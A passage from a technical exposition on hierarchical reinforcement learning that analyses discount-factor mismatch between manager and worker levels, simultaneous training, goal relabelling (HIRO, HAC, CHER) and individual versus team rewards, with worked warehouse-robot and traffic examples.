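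where κ is a number between 0 and 1. If one block counts as one step and κ is set to β/γ_m, this is the worker's objective up to constants. κ therefore equals the λ of the previous comparison, but it has a different use. *Multi-step Greedy Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains that λ usually controls how a learner *evaluates* a policy, while κ controls how it *improves* one.

The algorithm alternates between finding the policy that maximises this objective and calculating the new policy's values. Efroni and colleagues prove three things about it for problems with finitely many states and actions:

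- A round never lowers the expected return from any state, and it raises the return from at least one state unless the policy was already optimal.
- Once V is the optimal value function, the policies that maximise the objective are exactly the optimal ones.
- The largest shortfall from the optimal return shrinks in each round at least by the factor ξ = γ(1−κ)/(1−κγ).

Substituting β/γ_m for κ turns ξ into 1 − (worker's horizon)/(manager's horizon), which is the share that comes from the manager's estimates. The more the worker relies on estimates, the slower the guaranteed progress:

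| Setting, with γ_m = 0.99 | ξ | Rounds guaranteed to halve the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Matched factors | 0 | 1 (this round already finds the optimum) |
| γ_w = 0.99, k = 10 | 0.895 | 7 |
| γ_w = 0.99, k = 500 | 0.990 | 69 |

A hierarchy with unequal discount factors can therefore still reach the best policy for a given manager. However, unequal factors weaken the relation between the two objectives within a single update. The policy that maximises the worker's objective is at least as good as the old one, but it may not be the best. Only repeated updates, each with recalculated values, are guaranteed to reach the best policy.

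This result requires exact values, a complete maximisation in every round, and a worker that can choose the best behaviour separately in each state. HAAR's worker meets none of these conditions. The last is the hardest to drop, because a worker that cannot tell two situations apart may have no policy that is best in both, as with the robot that drives fast in every aisle.

A worker that learns gradually takes small steps along the slope of its objective rather than jumping to the maximum. If its values are accurate and it recognises every situation, these steps still improve the manager's objective. A small change in behaviour in one situation affects both objectives through the same expected residual, multiplied by βⁿ for the worker and by γ_mⁿ for the manager. Both weights are positive, so the two slopes have the same direction in each situation, but the worker learns more slowly about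 situations that arise late.

Moving only part of the way towards the best policy is less safe. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) proves that a mixture of the old policy and the maximising policy is guaranteed to be no worse than the old one only if the maximising policy has a weight of at least κ. In the paper's counterexample, a tightrope walker earns nothing by staying off the rope and reaches the goal by walking confidently across. A walker who sometimes steps onto the rope and then hesitates does worse than one who never tries.

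The required weight is 0.914 for k = 10 and 0.007 for k = 500. For matched factors it is 1, so only a complete switch is safe. In this respect, a short-sighted worker has an advantage. The theorem is consistent with matched factors being aligned, because the hesitant walker's score also falls on the worker's own objective. Methods like TRPO are designed to avoid such changes by following the slope of the objective instead of moving straight to its maximum.

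Lowering κ makes each round easier to solve but makes it achieve less, so an intermediate degree of mismatch may be best. In a simple planning task, Efroni and colleagues got the best performance with intermediate settings of κ. The best κ for a hierarchy presumably depends on how good the manager's values are, but this experiment had no manager.

### Discount factors that approach one

The condition in the proofs suggests another remedy, which is to keep both factors equal and move them closer to one. For blocks of ten steps, this has the following effect:

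| Both factors | Sum of manager's weights | Sum of worker's weights | Manager's weight after 50 blocks | Worker's weight after 50 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 10.5 | 0.605 | 0.0066 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 100.5 | 0.951 | 0.606 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 1,000.5 | 0.995 | 0.951 |

As the discount factors approach one, the two weights after any fixed number of blocks become more alike. But the manager's horizon grows just as fast, and the worker's stays only about a tenth as long. In a task that never ends, the two sums therefore do not approach each other.

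The best policies can still agree. Suppose a robot can deliver either one parcel in the current block or two parcels ten blocks later, and nothing else happens. The manager hasn't learned anything yet, so V is 0 everywhere and the rewards computed from V are also 0. With a discount of 0.99 per block, the two later parcels are worth 2·0.99¹⁰ = 1.81, so waiting is better. With the worker's discount of 0.904 per block, they are worth 0.73, so the worker takes the single parcel.

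Waiting is better at any discount per block above 0.933, so a worker with ten-step blocks chooses correctly if γ_w is above 0.9931. An exact match would require γ_w to be 0.999, but this choice does not.

The general form of this observation is Blackwell optimality. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor from some point up to one. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines a proof. For a fixed policy and starting state, the expected return is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so the returns of two policies, plotted against γ, either coincide or cross only finitely often. Only finitely many policies need to be compared, because it is enough to consider those that fix one action for each state.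 Once γ is past the last crossing of any two curves, the ranking of the policies no longer changes.

*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) states that the range of discount factors divides into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. The parcel example has two segments, which meet at 0.933. Grand-Clément and Petrik call the start of the last segment the Blackwell discount factor. Above it, every policy that is optimal for one discount factor is Blackwell-optimal, so two levels with different factors can agree on which policy is best.

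To apply this to a worker, hold the manager's policy and the length of a block fixed, and treat each block as one step. The following conditions then have to hold:

- The number of states and actions is finite.
- Both γ_m and γ_wᵏ lie above the threshold. The worker's factor decides, because γ_wᵏ is the smaller of the two, and γ_w itself has to be about k times closer to one than the threshold is.
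- The payments for reaching valued states do not change which policy is best.

Blackwell's theorem covers only the environment's rewards, so the last condition needs a separate argument. As the common factor γ approaches one, the multiplier γ − γᵏ shrinks towards zero, but the manager's values grow without limit. Their product approaches (k−1) times the long-run average reward per block that the *old* policies earn from the given state. If this average is the same wherever the robot starts, this part of the worker's reward becomes a constant. In the limit, the worker then correctly ranks policies with different long-run averages, though it may still misrank two with the same average.

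Where the robot starts can matter if some doors open only one way. Suppose a robot must choose one of two rooms and can't leave once inside. In room A it earns 5 per block. In room B it has so far earned nothing, although it could learn to earn 6. With k = 10, the reward and payment per block come to 5 + 9·5 = 50 for room A and 6 + 9·0 = 6 for room B, however close the discount factors are to one, so the worker chooses room A. If it also learns how to behave in room B, the next calculation of values raises room B to 6 + 9·6 = 60, and the worker chooses room B instead. Repeated rounds again lead to the better choice, which a single round misses.

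How close to one the discount factors must be depends heavily on the task. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, earlier work found problems in which 1/(1−threshold) is on the order of 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states. For 60 states, that is about a million, which would put the threshold near 0.999999. With blocks of ten steps, the worker's factor would have to be even closer to one. These problems involve chance and were built to be difficult. In the known bad cases without chance, 1/(1−threshold) grows more slowly with n.

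Allamigeon and colleagues improve the bounds in both directions, but they require rewards to be whole numbers and probabilities to be fractions with a known common denominator. Without such an assumption, no bound on the threshold exists, so a designer cannot determine a safe discount factor from the size of a task. Even the existence theorem does not apply as stated to HAAR's robots, because their joint angles vary continuously.

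### Short episodes

If every episode ends after at most N blocks, each level adds up only N weights. As the factors approach one, all N weights approach 1 at both levels, so the condition in the proofs works as intended. The totals for blocks of ten steps are:

| Blocks per episode | Both factors | Manager's total | Worker's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 2.97 | 2.72 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 9.56 | 6.63 |
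| 10 | 0.999 | 9.96 | 9.56 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 63.4 | 10.5 |

An episode counts as short here if it is much shorter than the worker's effective horizon, which is 100 steps for a discount factor of 0.99. Three blocks of ten steps fit well within this horizon. Ant Maze allowed up to 1,000 steps, or 100 blocks, so its longest episodes correspond to the last row. As the ant gets better at reaching the target, its episodes end sooner and the mismatch shrinks.

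### Skill lengths in HAAR

Swimmer Maze is an extreme case. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards* lists a final skill length of 500 steps, again with a discount factor of 0.99 at both levels. Episodes lasted at most 5,000 steps, so the manager made at most ten decisions in each. Over a block of 500 steps, the manager discounts by 0.99 and the worker by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.0066. Over ten blocks, the weights on the blocks add up to 9.56 for the manager and 1.007 for the worker.

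No reasonable reading of "not exceedingly large" covers this case, yet this is the task in which HAAR came to succeed almost every time. The formula for the mismatched objective suggests why. With β so small, the worker in effect maximises

R₀ + 0.983·V(s₁),

the reward in the present block plus nearly the full value of the state at its end. It does not have to plan the whole route, because the manager's values already indicate which places are closer to the target. This is close to the ordinary way of improving a policy one step at a time, and Efroni and colleagues' result for small κ covers its ideal version. The result in Swimmer Maze is therefore good evidence that a worker can do well by following the manager's values. It is no evidence that the approximation in the proof was accurate. The task was also forgiving, since the swimmer could not fall over and began with pre-trained skills.

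Li and colleagues shortened the skill length during training according to

kᵢ = k₁·e^(−τi),

where i is the number of the training round, k₁ the initial length and τ the speed of the decline, until it reached the minimum. In the two ant tasks it fell from 100 steps to 10, and in Swimmer Maze from 1,000 to 500. They chose τ so that the decline ended halfway through training. In the ant tasks, a skill would thus have lasted about 32 steps after a quarter of the training.

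They compared this with runs that used the final length from the start. Shortening the skills generally sped up learning but had no notable effect on final performance. They attribute the similar final performance to both versions ending with the same k.

The schedule also changes how much the worker relies on the manager's estimates. In a task without a time limit, they would make up 98 per cent of the worker's objective at k = 100 and 90 per cent at k = 10, so the worker depends on them most at the beginning, when they are worst. Pre-training the skills reduces this problem.

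With a fixed γ_m, the schedule also alters the global objective, as a change of K or α does in HiMPo. A reward 500 steps ahead has a weight of 0.951 when k is 100 and 0.605 when k is 10. A designer could avoid both effects by keeping the worker's factor at 0.999 and setting γ_m to 0.999ᵏ, which rises from 0.905 to 0.990 as k falls from 100 to 10. The levels would then stay matched, and the discount per time step would stay constant.

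### Goal intervals in HiMPo

Marzi and colleagues directly varied the gap between time scales in a foraging game. Ten agents can eat the food they find, for an immediate reward, or deliver it to a fixed place, which gives no immediate reward but prolongs the episode. Episodes start at 100 steps and can grow to 500. The hierarchy had only two levels, with one manager that sent every agent a new goal every K steps. The researchers tried K = 2, 5 and 15 on three map sizes, with eight runs for each combination.

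They conclude that performance is on average robust to the choice of K. More frequent goals could help in the easier versions but hurt in the hardest one, where the map measures 15 by 15 squares and agents need more steps to find and deliver food. The results appear only as learning curves, so the size of these differences is hard to judge. For the discount factor of 0.99 that they used throughout, the three settings compare as follows:

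| K | Worker's discount per goal | Manager's effective horizon in time steps | Share of estimates in an endless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.980 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.951 | 500 | 80% |
| 15 | 0.860 | 1,500 | 93% |

If the mismatch were the main obstacle, K = 2 should have done best everywhere, and most clearly in long and difficult tasks. The reported results in the hardest version suggest the opposite. But K changes several things at once. At K = 2, the manager's horizon is only 200 steps in a game that can last 500, so the hierarchy may have undervalued the late benefits of delivering food. That would hurt most on the large map. Marzi and colleagues instead suggest that the larger map calls for less frequent goals. A trial that varied K while keeping the discount per time step constant would distinguish the two explanations, but neither they nor Li and colleagues report one.

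Another of Marzi and colleagues' experiments concerns the worker's dependence on estimates. In the grid exploration task, robots change sub-managers as they move between areas. The workers' rewards include the values of these later sub-managers only up to a cut-off. In the proof, the values cancel wherever the cut-off lies, so its position should not affect which policy is best. In the experiment, however, an early cut-off gave higher returns than a late one, and removing the sub-managers' values from the workers' rewards altogether made performance worse.

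Marzi and colleagues suggest that the values guide the workers towards the global objective, but that a long series of them makes it harder to tell which action deserves credit. The values could also matter because the levels have different horizons. With a discount factor of 0.99 on every level, a worker looks 100 steps ahead and its sub-manager 500, so without the values nothing offsets the worker's steeper discounting of later rewards. We cannot tell from the experiment whether the values changed which policy the workers preferred or only helped them learn it.

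## What changes when all levels learn at the same time?

The proofs for HAAR and HiMPo cover only the case where one level changes at a time, but both methods update all levels together. Each level's experience then goes out of date as the other levels change, and two changes that would each help alone can cancel out when made together.

### Experience that goes out of date

The outcome of setting a goal depends on how the worker pursues it, so the manager's records of past outcomes become unreliable as the worker learns. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

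Suppose the warehouse manager has asked a robot to fetch heavy goods 1,000 times. The robot succeeded in 10% of the first 900 attempts and, after it had learned to lift properly, in 80% of the last 100. A success earns 10, so fetching heavy goods is now worth 8, but the average over all 1,000 attempts is 0.9·1 + 0.1·8 = 1.7. A manager that learns from this average will ask the robot to sweep the floor instead, which is worth 3.

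This mainly affects off-policy methods, which store experience and reuse it many times. On-policy methods such as TRPO and PPO learn only from the latest batch. HAAR and HiMPPO are both on-policy, but their value functions still carry over from one batch to the next and lag behind the worker as it learns.

Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues (2019), in *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, derive a bound on how far the outcome of a goal can shift in one update. The shift is the largest change in the probability of any outcome. Let ε be the largest KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the worker's old and new policies in any situation. If a goal lasts k steps, then

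shift ≤ √(2kε) · (b√c/f)²ᵏ,

where b and f are upper and lower limits on the probability of any action, and c is an upper limit on the probability of any next state. Let ε be 0.01, k be 10, b be 0.9, f be 0.1 and c be 1. The first factor is then 0.45 and the second is 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹. No shift can exceed 1, so in this case the bound is empty.

A shorter argument gives a more useful figure. Only the worker's choices differ between the old and the new behaviour, so the divergences of the k steps add up to at most kε. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then gives

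shift ≤ √(kε/2),

which is 0.22 for the same numbers. If outcomes are worth between 0 and 10, the value of a goal moves by at most 2.2 in one update. For goals that last 100 steps, the limit on the shift rises to 0.71, and for 500 steps it exceeds 1 and no longer rules anything out. The manager's knowledge can therefore age faster when goals last longer. Li and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 for TRPO, but TRPO limits the average divergence rather than the largest, so these figures are only a rough guide to HAAR.

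### Two good changes that cancel out

Simultaneous updates can fail even with fresh data. Suppose a manager names the parcel's location as the target, but the robot always stops 2 metres to the left of the place named. The return is minus the square of the robot's distance from the parcel, so it is −4. The manager could name a place 2 metres further right, or the worker could steer 2 metres further right, and either change alone would raise the return to 0. If both happen at once, the robot stops 2 metres to the right of the parcel and the return is still −4. In the next round both levels correct to the left, and the robot again stops 2 metres to the left of the parcel. The two levels are aligned throughout, because both train on the global objective.

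Smaller steps let the error shrink even when all levels correct it at once. If each of n levels corrects a fraction f of the error, each round multiplies the error by 1 − n·f, so it shrinks as long as f is below 2/n. That limit is 1 for two levels and two thirds for three. For example, two levels that each correct a quarter of the error halve it every round.

In general, the gain from changing two levels is

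total gain = manager's gain alone + worker's gain alone + interaction.

Halving the size of both levels' policy updates roughly halves the gain from each update alone, but cuts the effect of their interaction to about a quarter. The separate gains therefore outweigh the interaction when the updates are small enough, unless those gains are close to zero. TRPO and PPO restrict how far a policy moves in one update, which may be why simultaneous training works as well as it does.

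### Alternation can also stop short

Updating one level at a time prevents such collisions, but the team can still get stuck below the joint optimum, as the warehouse did when it handled only small parts. A simpler example shows how it can get unstuck. Suppose the manager can send goal L or goal R. The worker already responds well to L, which earns 5. R would earn 10 if the worker responded correctly, but its current response earns 0.

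| | Worker's present response to R | Right response to R |
|---|---|---|
| Manager sends L | 5 | 5 |
| Manager sends R | 0 | 10 |

The manager maximises the return by always sending L. The worker then never receives R, so when its turn comes, changing its response to R would not affect the return, which stays at 5.

Exploration can break the deadlock. If the manager has to send R a tenth of the time, the return first drops to 4.5. But the worker now gains by learning the correct response to R, which raises the return to 5.5. The manager can then switch to sending R nine-tenths of the time, for a return of 9.5.

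Without a fixed rule for exploration, the result depends on which level learns faster. Let p be the probability that the manager sends R, and q the probability that the worker responds to it correctly. The return is

J_global = 5(1 − p) + 10pq.

The slope is 10q − 5 in p and 10p in q. The manager moves away from R while q is below 0.5, and the worker keeps improving as long as it receives R. If both follow their slopes in small steps at the same speed, p + q changes at a rate of 10(p + q − 0.5). The team reaches 10 if p + q starts above 0.5 and gets stuck at 5 if it starts below.

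If p starts at 0.5 and q at 0.2, for instance, p falls to 0.4 while q rises to 0.5, and then both rise to 1. Training the levels strictly in turn can lead to a worse solution from the same start. If the manager goes first and fully maximises its objective, it compares 5 for L with 2 for R and drops R permanently. Even when the levels train together, the manager stops sending R if p and q both start at 0.2, because q has only reached 0.28 by then. Pre-training the worker makes this less likely by raising the starting value of q.

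### The evidence from Ant Maze

Li and colleagues compared alternate and concurrent training in Ant Maze. In the alternate scheme, which matches the proof, they updated the manager from one batch of experience and the worker from the next. In the concurrent scheme, they updated both levels from every batch. Both schemes had the same final success rate, but the concurrent one reached it about twice as fast.

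We would expect a factor of two if simultaneous updates did no harm, because the alternating scheme uses two batches for the same two updates. The result is therefore good evidence that the levels did not interfere with each other's learning in this task. But it comes from one robot in one maze, with two levels, pre-trained skills and a learning algorithm that takes small steps. Equal final success also does not show that either scheme found the joint optimum, because both could have stopped at the same inferior solution.

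Marzi and colleagues cite this paper to justify training all of HiMPo's levels together. HiMPo has up to three levels and many workers, so more policies change at once than in Ant Maze. Strict alternation would also need more batches there, three per round for three levels. HiMPPO's good results show that concurrent training can work in this setting, but the comparison in Ant Maze cannot show how much concurrent training reduces performance here, if at all.

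### Relabelling old goals

*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, which is off-policy and so has to deal with old records directly. Every c steps, its manager sets a goal, which is a desired change in the robot's position and limbs. The worker's reward at each step is minus the remaining distance to the goal. The worker can safely reuse its old records because that reward depends only on the goal and the state reached, but the manager can't, because its records show what an earlier worker did with each goal.

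Before the manager learns from an old record, HIRO replaces the goal in it:

1. Take the states and actions of the recorded c steps.
2. Draw up ten candidate goals: the original one, the change that actually happened, and eight random goals centred on that change.
3. For each candidate, calculate what the *present* worker would do in the recorded states.
4. Choose the candidate whose actions are closest to the recorded ones, measured by the sum of squared differences.
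5. Put this goal into the record and leave the states and rewards as they were.

Suppose an early worker moved only half as far as the manager's goal specified, so the record pairs the goal "4 metres east" with a movement of 2 metres. The present worker moves the full distance, so it would repeat the recorded actions if the goal were "2 metres east". Replacing the recorded goal with that one makes the record match what the manager can now expect from the worker. The correction is only approximate when none of the ten candidate goals would make the present worker act as the old one did.

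Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on four tasks with a simulated ant. In Ant Push, the ant has to walk around a block and push it aside, because pushing it straight ahead blocks the way to the target. In Ant Fall, the ant has to push a block into a chasm and cross over the block. The scores below are for the best policy within 10 million steps, averaged over ten runs. The Ant Gather score is the number of apples minus the number of bombs, and the other scores are success rates.

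| Method | Ant Gather | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| SNN4HRL (frozen worker) | 1.92 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

HIRO without relabelling often did quite well, but it fell clearly behind the full version in Ant Push and Ant Fall. The harm from non-stationarity therefore depended on the task, and it was not pronounced in Ant Maze. HAAR's comparison used a similar maze, which is a reason for caution about its results, although HAAR's on-policy learning avoids most of the trouble with old records.

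Nachum and colleagues also tried removing the non-stationarity altogether. They trained the worker on random goals for 2 million steps, froze it, and then trained only the manager. This did better than HIRO in Ant Gather, which suggests that relabelling is an imperfect correction. It did worse in the harder navigation tasks, because the worker could no longer adapt to the parts of the maze it reached later.

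Relabelling doesn't change the worker's reward, so a HIRO worker can still be misaligned in the same way as the worker in the red and blue landmarks example.

### Treating the state reached as the goal

HIRO estimates the value of each goal given the current worker. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, instead train each level as if the levels below it were already optimal. Their method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), does this by rewriting recorded experience in hindsight. Because an optimal worker does not change, the manager's problem stays the same throughout training.

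Suppose the manager sends a robot to shelf 9 and allows it five steps, but the robot only gets to shelf 6. HAC records that the manager asked for shelf 6 and the robot went there. A perfect worker sent to shelf 6 would have produced the same record. The manager's reward is 0 if the robot has reached the final target and −1 otherwise, so the robot's path doesn't affect it.

Rewards of 0 are rare at first. HAC therefore copies the records and, in the copy, replaces the target with a place the robot actually reached. Each copied sequence then contains at least one success, and the policy learns to reach targets in general.

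Hindsight alone has a serious flaw. The manager only ever learns about places the robot has reached within the time allowed, so its estimates for distant places are guesses, and it may start sending impossible goals because the guesses happen to be high. HAC tests for this. In a fixed share of cases, the lower levels act without any random exploration. If they still miss the goal, the manager receives a penalty equal to the number of steps allowed, here −5. The effect depends on the goal:

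- If no worker could reach it in time, the penalty is the only evidence, and its value falls to −5.
- If the present worker can reach it, the test changes almost nothing.
- If a better worker could reach it but the present one cannot, its value lies in between. With nine hindsight records at −3 and one penalty at −5, the average is −3.2, so the manager remains optimistic.

This optimism can resolve the deadlock between L and R. If the robot has ever ended up where R would have sent it, HAC credits R with what a competent worker would earn. The manager then sends R, and the worker gets the practice it needs. HIRO would keep valuing R by what the current worker can do with it. Levy and colleagues similarly say that HIRO's manager may have to wait for the worker to converge before it can learn a useful policy. But under HAC's optimism, the team earns 0 instead of 5 while the worker is learning.

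In tests on grid worlds and simulated robots, HAC did better with three levels than with two, and both did better than a learner without levels. HAC also outperformed versions of itself without goal tests and versions that penalised every missed goal, including those missed through random exploration. With two levels, it clearly outperformed HIRO on three robot tasks. However, HAC also used made-up targets to learn from rare rewards and HIRO did not, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of how they treat non-stationarity.

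The ranking reverses in other tests. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared relabelling methods within the same system on a U-shaped Ant Maze. HIRO-style and HAC-style relabelling both sped up learning, but HIRO-style did better.

HAC also restricts what the global objective can be. Its upper levels can be rewarded only for where the robot ends up, because nobody knows which path an optimal worker would have taken. In the warehouse, the manager could learn to send robots to the packing station in as few decisions as possible, but not to avoid routes where they drop parcels.

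### A manager that shares the worker's objective

Kreidieh and colleagues address a different difficulty. When a goal leads to a poor result, the manager cannot tell whether the goal was bad or the worker failed to carry it out. In their method, CHER, the manager therefore maximises

J_manager = (environment's return) + λ · (worker's return for following goals).

The manager's goal is an input to the worker's neural network, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the goal would change the worker's expected return. It then adjusts the manager to increase both that return and the environment reward. As a result, the manager tends to choose goals that the worker can reach. Kreidieh and colleagues also found that the worker's policy changed less between updates, which makes the manager's learning problem more stable.

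The experiments compared CHER with the same hierarchy at λ = 0, using ten runs for each. In Ant Gather, CHER reached a return of 4.10 ± 0.18, while the λ = 0 hierarchy reached 3.04 ± 0.54. In a simulation where automated vehicles try to prevent traffic jams on a single-lane road, CHER reached 4,546 ± 431, compared with 3,852 ± 200. In Ant Maze, the two did about equally well when the target was straight ahead, but CHER learned faster when it was around a corner. Adding CHER's objective to HAC improved HAC in Ant Gather, though the combination still did worse than CHER alone.

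The best weights were small, between 0.005 and 0.02 depending on the task. With larger ones, training slowed down or stopped. One likely reason is that the added term makes the manager less aligned. Let goal L earn the team 5 and goal R earn it 10, this time with the worker's present behaviour. The worker follows L almost perfectly, for a goal return of −1, but stays far from the exact position that R specifies, for a goal return of −300. The manager's objective is then:

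| Weight λ | Goal L | Goal R |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.01 | 4.99 | 7.00 |
| 0.02 | 4.98 | 4.00 |

Above a weight of about 0.017, the manager prefers L and the team loses half its return. A manager trained with HAC may ask for things the worker cannot do yet, which gives the worker a chance to learn them, whereas CHER rewards the manager for staying within the worker's present abilities. In the original example, where R earns 0 until the worker learns it, CHER would make the manager abandon R even sooner.

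### Each level as the environment of the next

*TAG* (Paolo, Benechehab and colleagues, 2025) builds deeper hierarchies by giving every level the same interface. Each level treats the one below as its environment, sending down an action and getting back an observation and a reward. At each step, the lower level adds this action to what it observes, chooses its own action, passes that down, and then sends the results back up. Designers can therefore stack any number of levels and use a different learning algorithm in each.

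In the experiments, each upper level's reward was the sum of the rewards from the agents below it, so no level had to reach goals that another level set. Even with this interface, an upper level's environment is non-stationary because the agents below it keep learning. Paolo and colleagues chose PPO and its multi-agent version, MAPPO, partly because neither stores old experience.

The experiments used hierarchies of two and three levels with four agents at the bottom, and five runs for each. In a task where the agents have to spread out over several places without colliding, only the three-level systems that passed observations up unchanged matched a hand-written strategy. Two-level systems eventually performed about as well as MAPPO and independent PPO learners, but reached that performance sooner. In a second task, where the agents have to balance an object together, a three-level system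 that learned to compress the observations it passed up did best. The same compression made results worse in the first task. These results show that three levels can learn together successfully, at least with four agents and episodes of 100 steps.

Paolo and colleagues leave convergence proofs for deep hierarchies to future work. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* covers two levels that learn by Q-learning, but HAAR, HiMPPO and the systems Paolo and colleagues tested use other algorithms.

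## When does rewarding each worker separately serve the whole team?

The HiMPo theorems of Marzi and colleagues assume that all workers have the same expected return, so that raising one worker's return raises the team's in proportion. If workers differ, or if one can gain at another's expense, a worker may increase its own reward while leaving the team worse off.

### Workers who are not alike

Suppose the north area has a strong robot and a light one, and the manager can ask for either heavy goods or small parts:

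| Manager's goal | Strong robot's return | Light robot's return | Mean | Team return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy goods | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Small parts | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The manager's reward is the mean over the workers in the area, so the manager chooses heavy goods. This is right for the team, but it lowers the light robot's return from 4 to 0.

The conflict also affects the sub-manager, whose reward for a goal combines the manager's advantage with the return of the robot that receives it. When the manager switches from small parts to heavy goods, the mean return rises by 1. The sub-manager's total reward therefore rises by 1 + 6 = 7 for goals it gives the strong robot and changes by 1 − 4 = −3 for goals it gives the light one. A sub-manager with a separate policy for the light robot would work against the switch.

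The average of 7 and −3 is 2, twice the rise in the mean, as it would be with identical workers. The algebra of the proof therefore still works for unequal returns if all robots share one policy and the designer defines the global objective as their average return. But robots can share a policy only if they have the same kinds of observations and actions. Marzi and colleagues leave teams with different kinds of agents to future work.

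Areas with different numbers of workers cause a further problem. Suppose one area has three robots and another has one. A change in the manager's policy lowers the return of each of the three robots by 1 and raises the single robot's return by 2. The area means change by −1 and +2, so the manager's reward, averaged over both areas, rises by 0.5, while the team return falls by 1. Marzi and colleagues chose means over totals because the number of workers in an area varies. Using means is harmless if all workers have the same expected return, since such a change could not then occur.

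Identical robots can still have different returns. A robot that starts every episode next to the packing station will deliver more than one that starts in a far corner. Robots have equal expected returns only if they all have the same chances, for example because they are all placed at random, as in the grid exploration task.

### Identical workers in a social dilemma

Two identical robots use the same aisle. A robot cooperates if it keeps the aisle clear, and defects if it parks there to load faster. Its return depends on both choices, as in the prisoner's dilemma:

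| | Other robot cooperates | Other robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Robot defects | 5 | 1 |

Let both robots follow one shared policy, which cooperates with probability p. Each robot's expected return is then

J(p) = 3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p².

Each player's expected payoff is 1 if both always defect, 2.25 if both cooperate half the time and 3 if both always cooperate, so the best shared policy is to always cooperate.

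When only one robot's policy changes and the other still cooperates with probability q, the slope of the first robot's return with respect to its own probability of cooperating is −(1 + q). This is negative for every q because defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other robot cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other robot defects. An update that credits each robot only for the effect of its own action on its own return therefore moves the shared policy towards defection, where both robots earn 1.

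The two calculations disagree because a change in a shared policy affects a robot in two ways:

slope of J(p) = −(1 + p) + (4 − p) = 3 − 2p

The term −(1 + p) is the effect of the robot's own action, and 4 − p is the effect of the action taken by the other robot, which follows the same policy. At p = 0.5, these terms are −1.5 and +3.5, for a total of +2.

HiMPo's theorem for workers concerns the full slope, because it maximises over the shared policy and all workers therefore change together. The theorem assumes that the other levels stay fixed, but not that the other workers do. However, Marzi and colleagues train each policy on local trajectories, which pair a worker's actions with that worker's own rewards. This leaves out 4 − p, the effect of cooperating on the other robot's reward. Following the full slope would require crediting each action with the rewards of all the workers it affects.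 When the other robot cooperates, cooperating would then be worth 6 and defecting 5.

Three levels reduce the problem without removing it. With both robots in one area, each is in effect rewarded with its own return plus the mean of the two:

| | Other robot cooperates | Other robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cooperates | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 |
| Robot defects | 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

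Defecting is now better only if the other robot cooperates more than a quarter of the time. Local updates would settle with each robot cooperating a quarter of the time and earning 1.69, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection but far below the 3 from mutual cooperation. For cooperation to be better whatever the other robot does, the mean reward would need a weight above 4, but HiMPo gives it a weight of 1.

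Marzi and colleagues restrict hierarchies of more than two levels to cooperative tasks, but allow two-level hierarchies when agents' interests partly conflict. A two-level hierarchy maximises each worker's return separately, so these two robots would both have a strong incentive to defect. The method can be used in such cases, but it does not guarantee the best result for the team.

Their foraging game has such a mixture of interests. Delivering an item extends the episode by ten steps per unit of the item's value, which benefits all ten agents, but only the agent that delivers it gives up eating it. Suppose that eating an item earns its value, that each agent earns r per step, and that we ignore discounting and the time limit. Delivering then earns the agent more than eating if r is above 0.1, and earns the team more if r is above 0.01. The agent's interests conflict with the team's only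 when r is between 0.01 and 0.1.

### Difference rewards

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) studies how to choose individual rewards that serve a common objective. It calls a system factored if changing only one agent raises that agent's reward exactly when it raises the global objective. This applies the "same improvements" claim to each worker instead of each level.

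Rewarding each worker separately can hurt the team even when the individual rewards add up to the global objective. In the dilemma, the robots' returns add up to the team return, but a robot that switches to defection gains 2 while the team loses 1.

Wolpert and Tumer illustrate the same failure with traffic. Two routes connect two towns, and each consists of a narrow road and a wide one. With x drivers on a road, the cost to each is 10x if it is narrow and 50 + x if it is wide. Six drivers split evenly between the routes, so each trip costs 30 + 53 = 83. Then a new road opens that costs 10 + x and lets drivers use both narrow roads in one trip. The first driver to use it has a cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, which is 2 less than before. But the cost rises by 10 for each of the three other drivers on the second narrow road, and falls by only 1 for each of the two left on the wide road that the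 driver abandoned. The total cost rises by 30 − 2 − 2 = 26. Once no driver can lower their own cost by switching, every trip costs 92, up from 83.

A difference reward charges each agent for such side effects:

agent's reward = G(what happened) − G(what happened, with the agent's contribution replaced by a fixed default)

An agent's difference reward is the global objective G minus the value G would have without that agent. Wolpert and Tumer call this the wonderful life utility, after the film in which a man sees the world as it would be without him. They prove that it makes a system factored. The subtracted term does not depend on what the agent does, so any change in the agent's behaviour changes its reward by exactly as much as it changes G. In the notation used for levels, the reward is a·J_global + b with a = 1. Under a difference reward, the driver who saved 2 by taking the new road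 would have lost 26.

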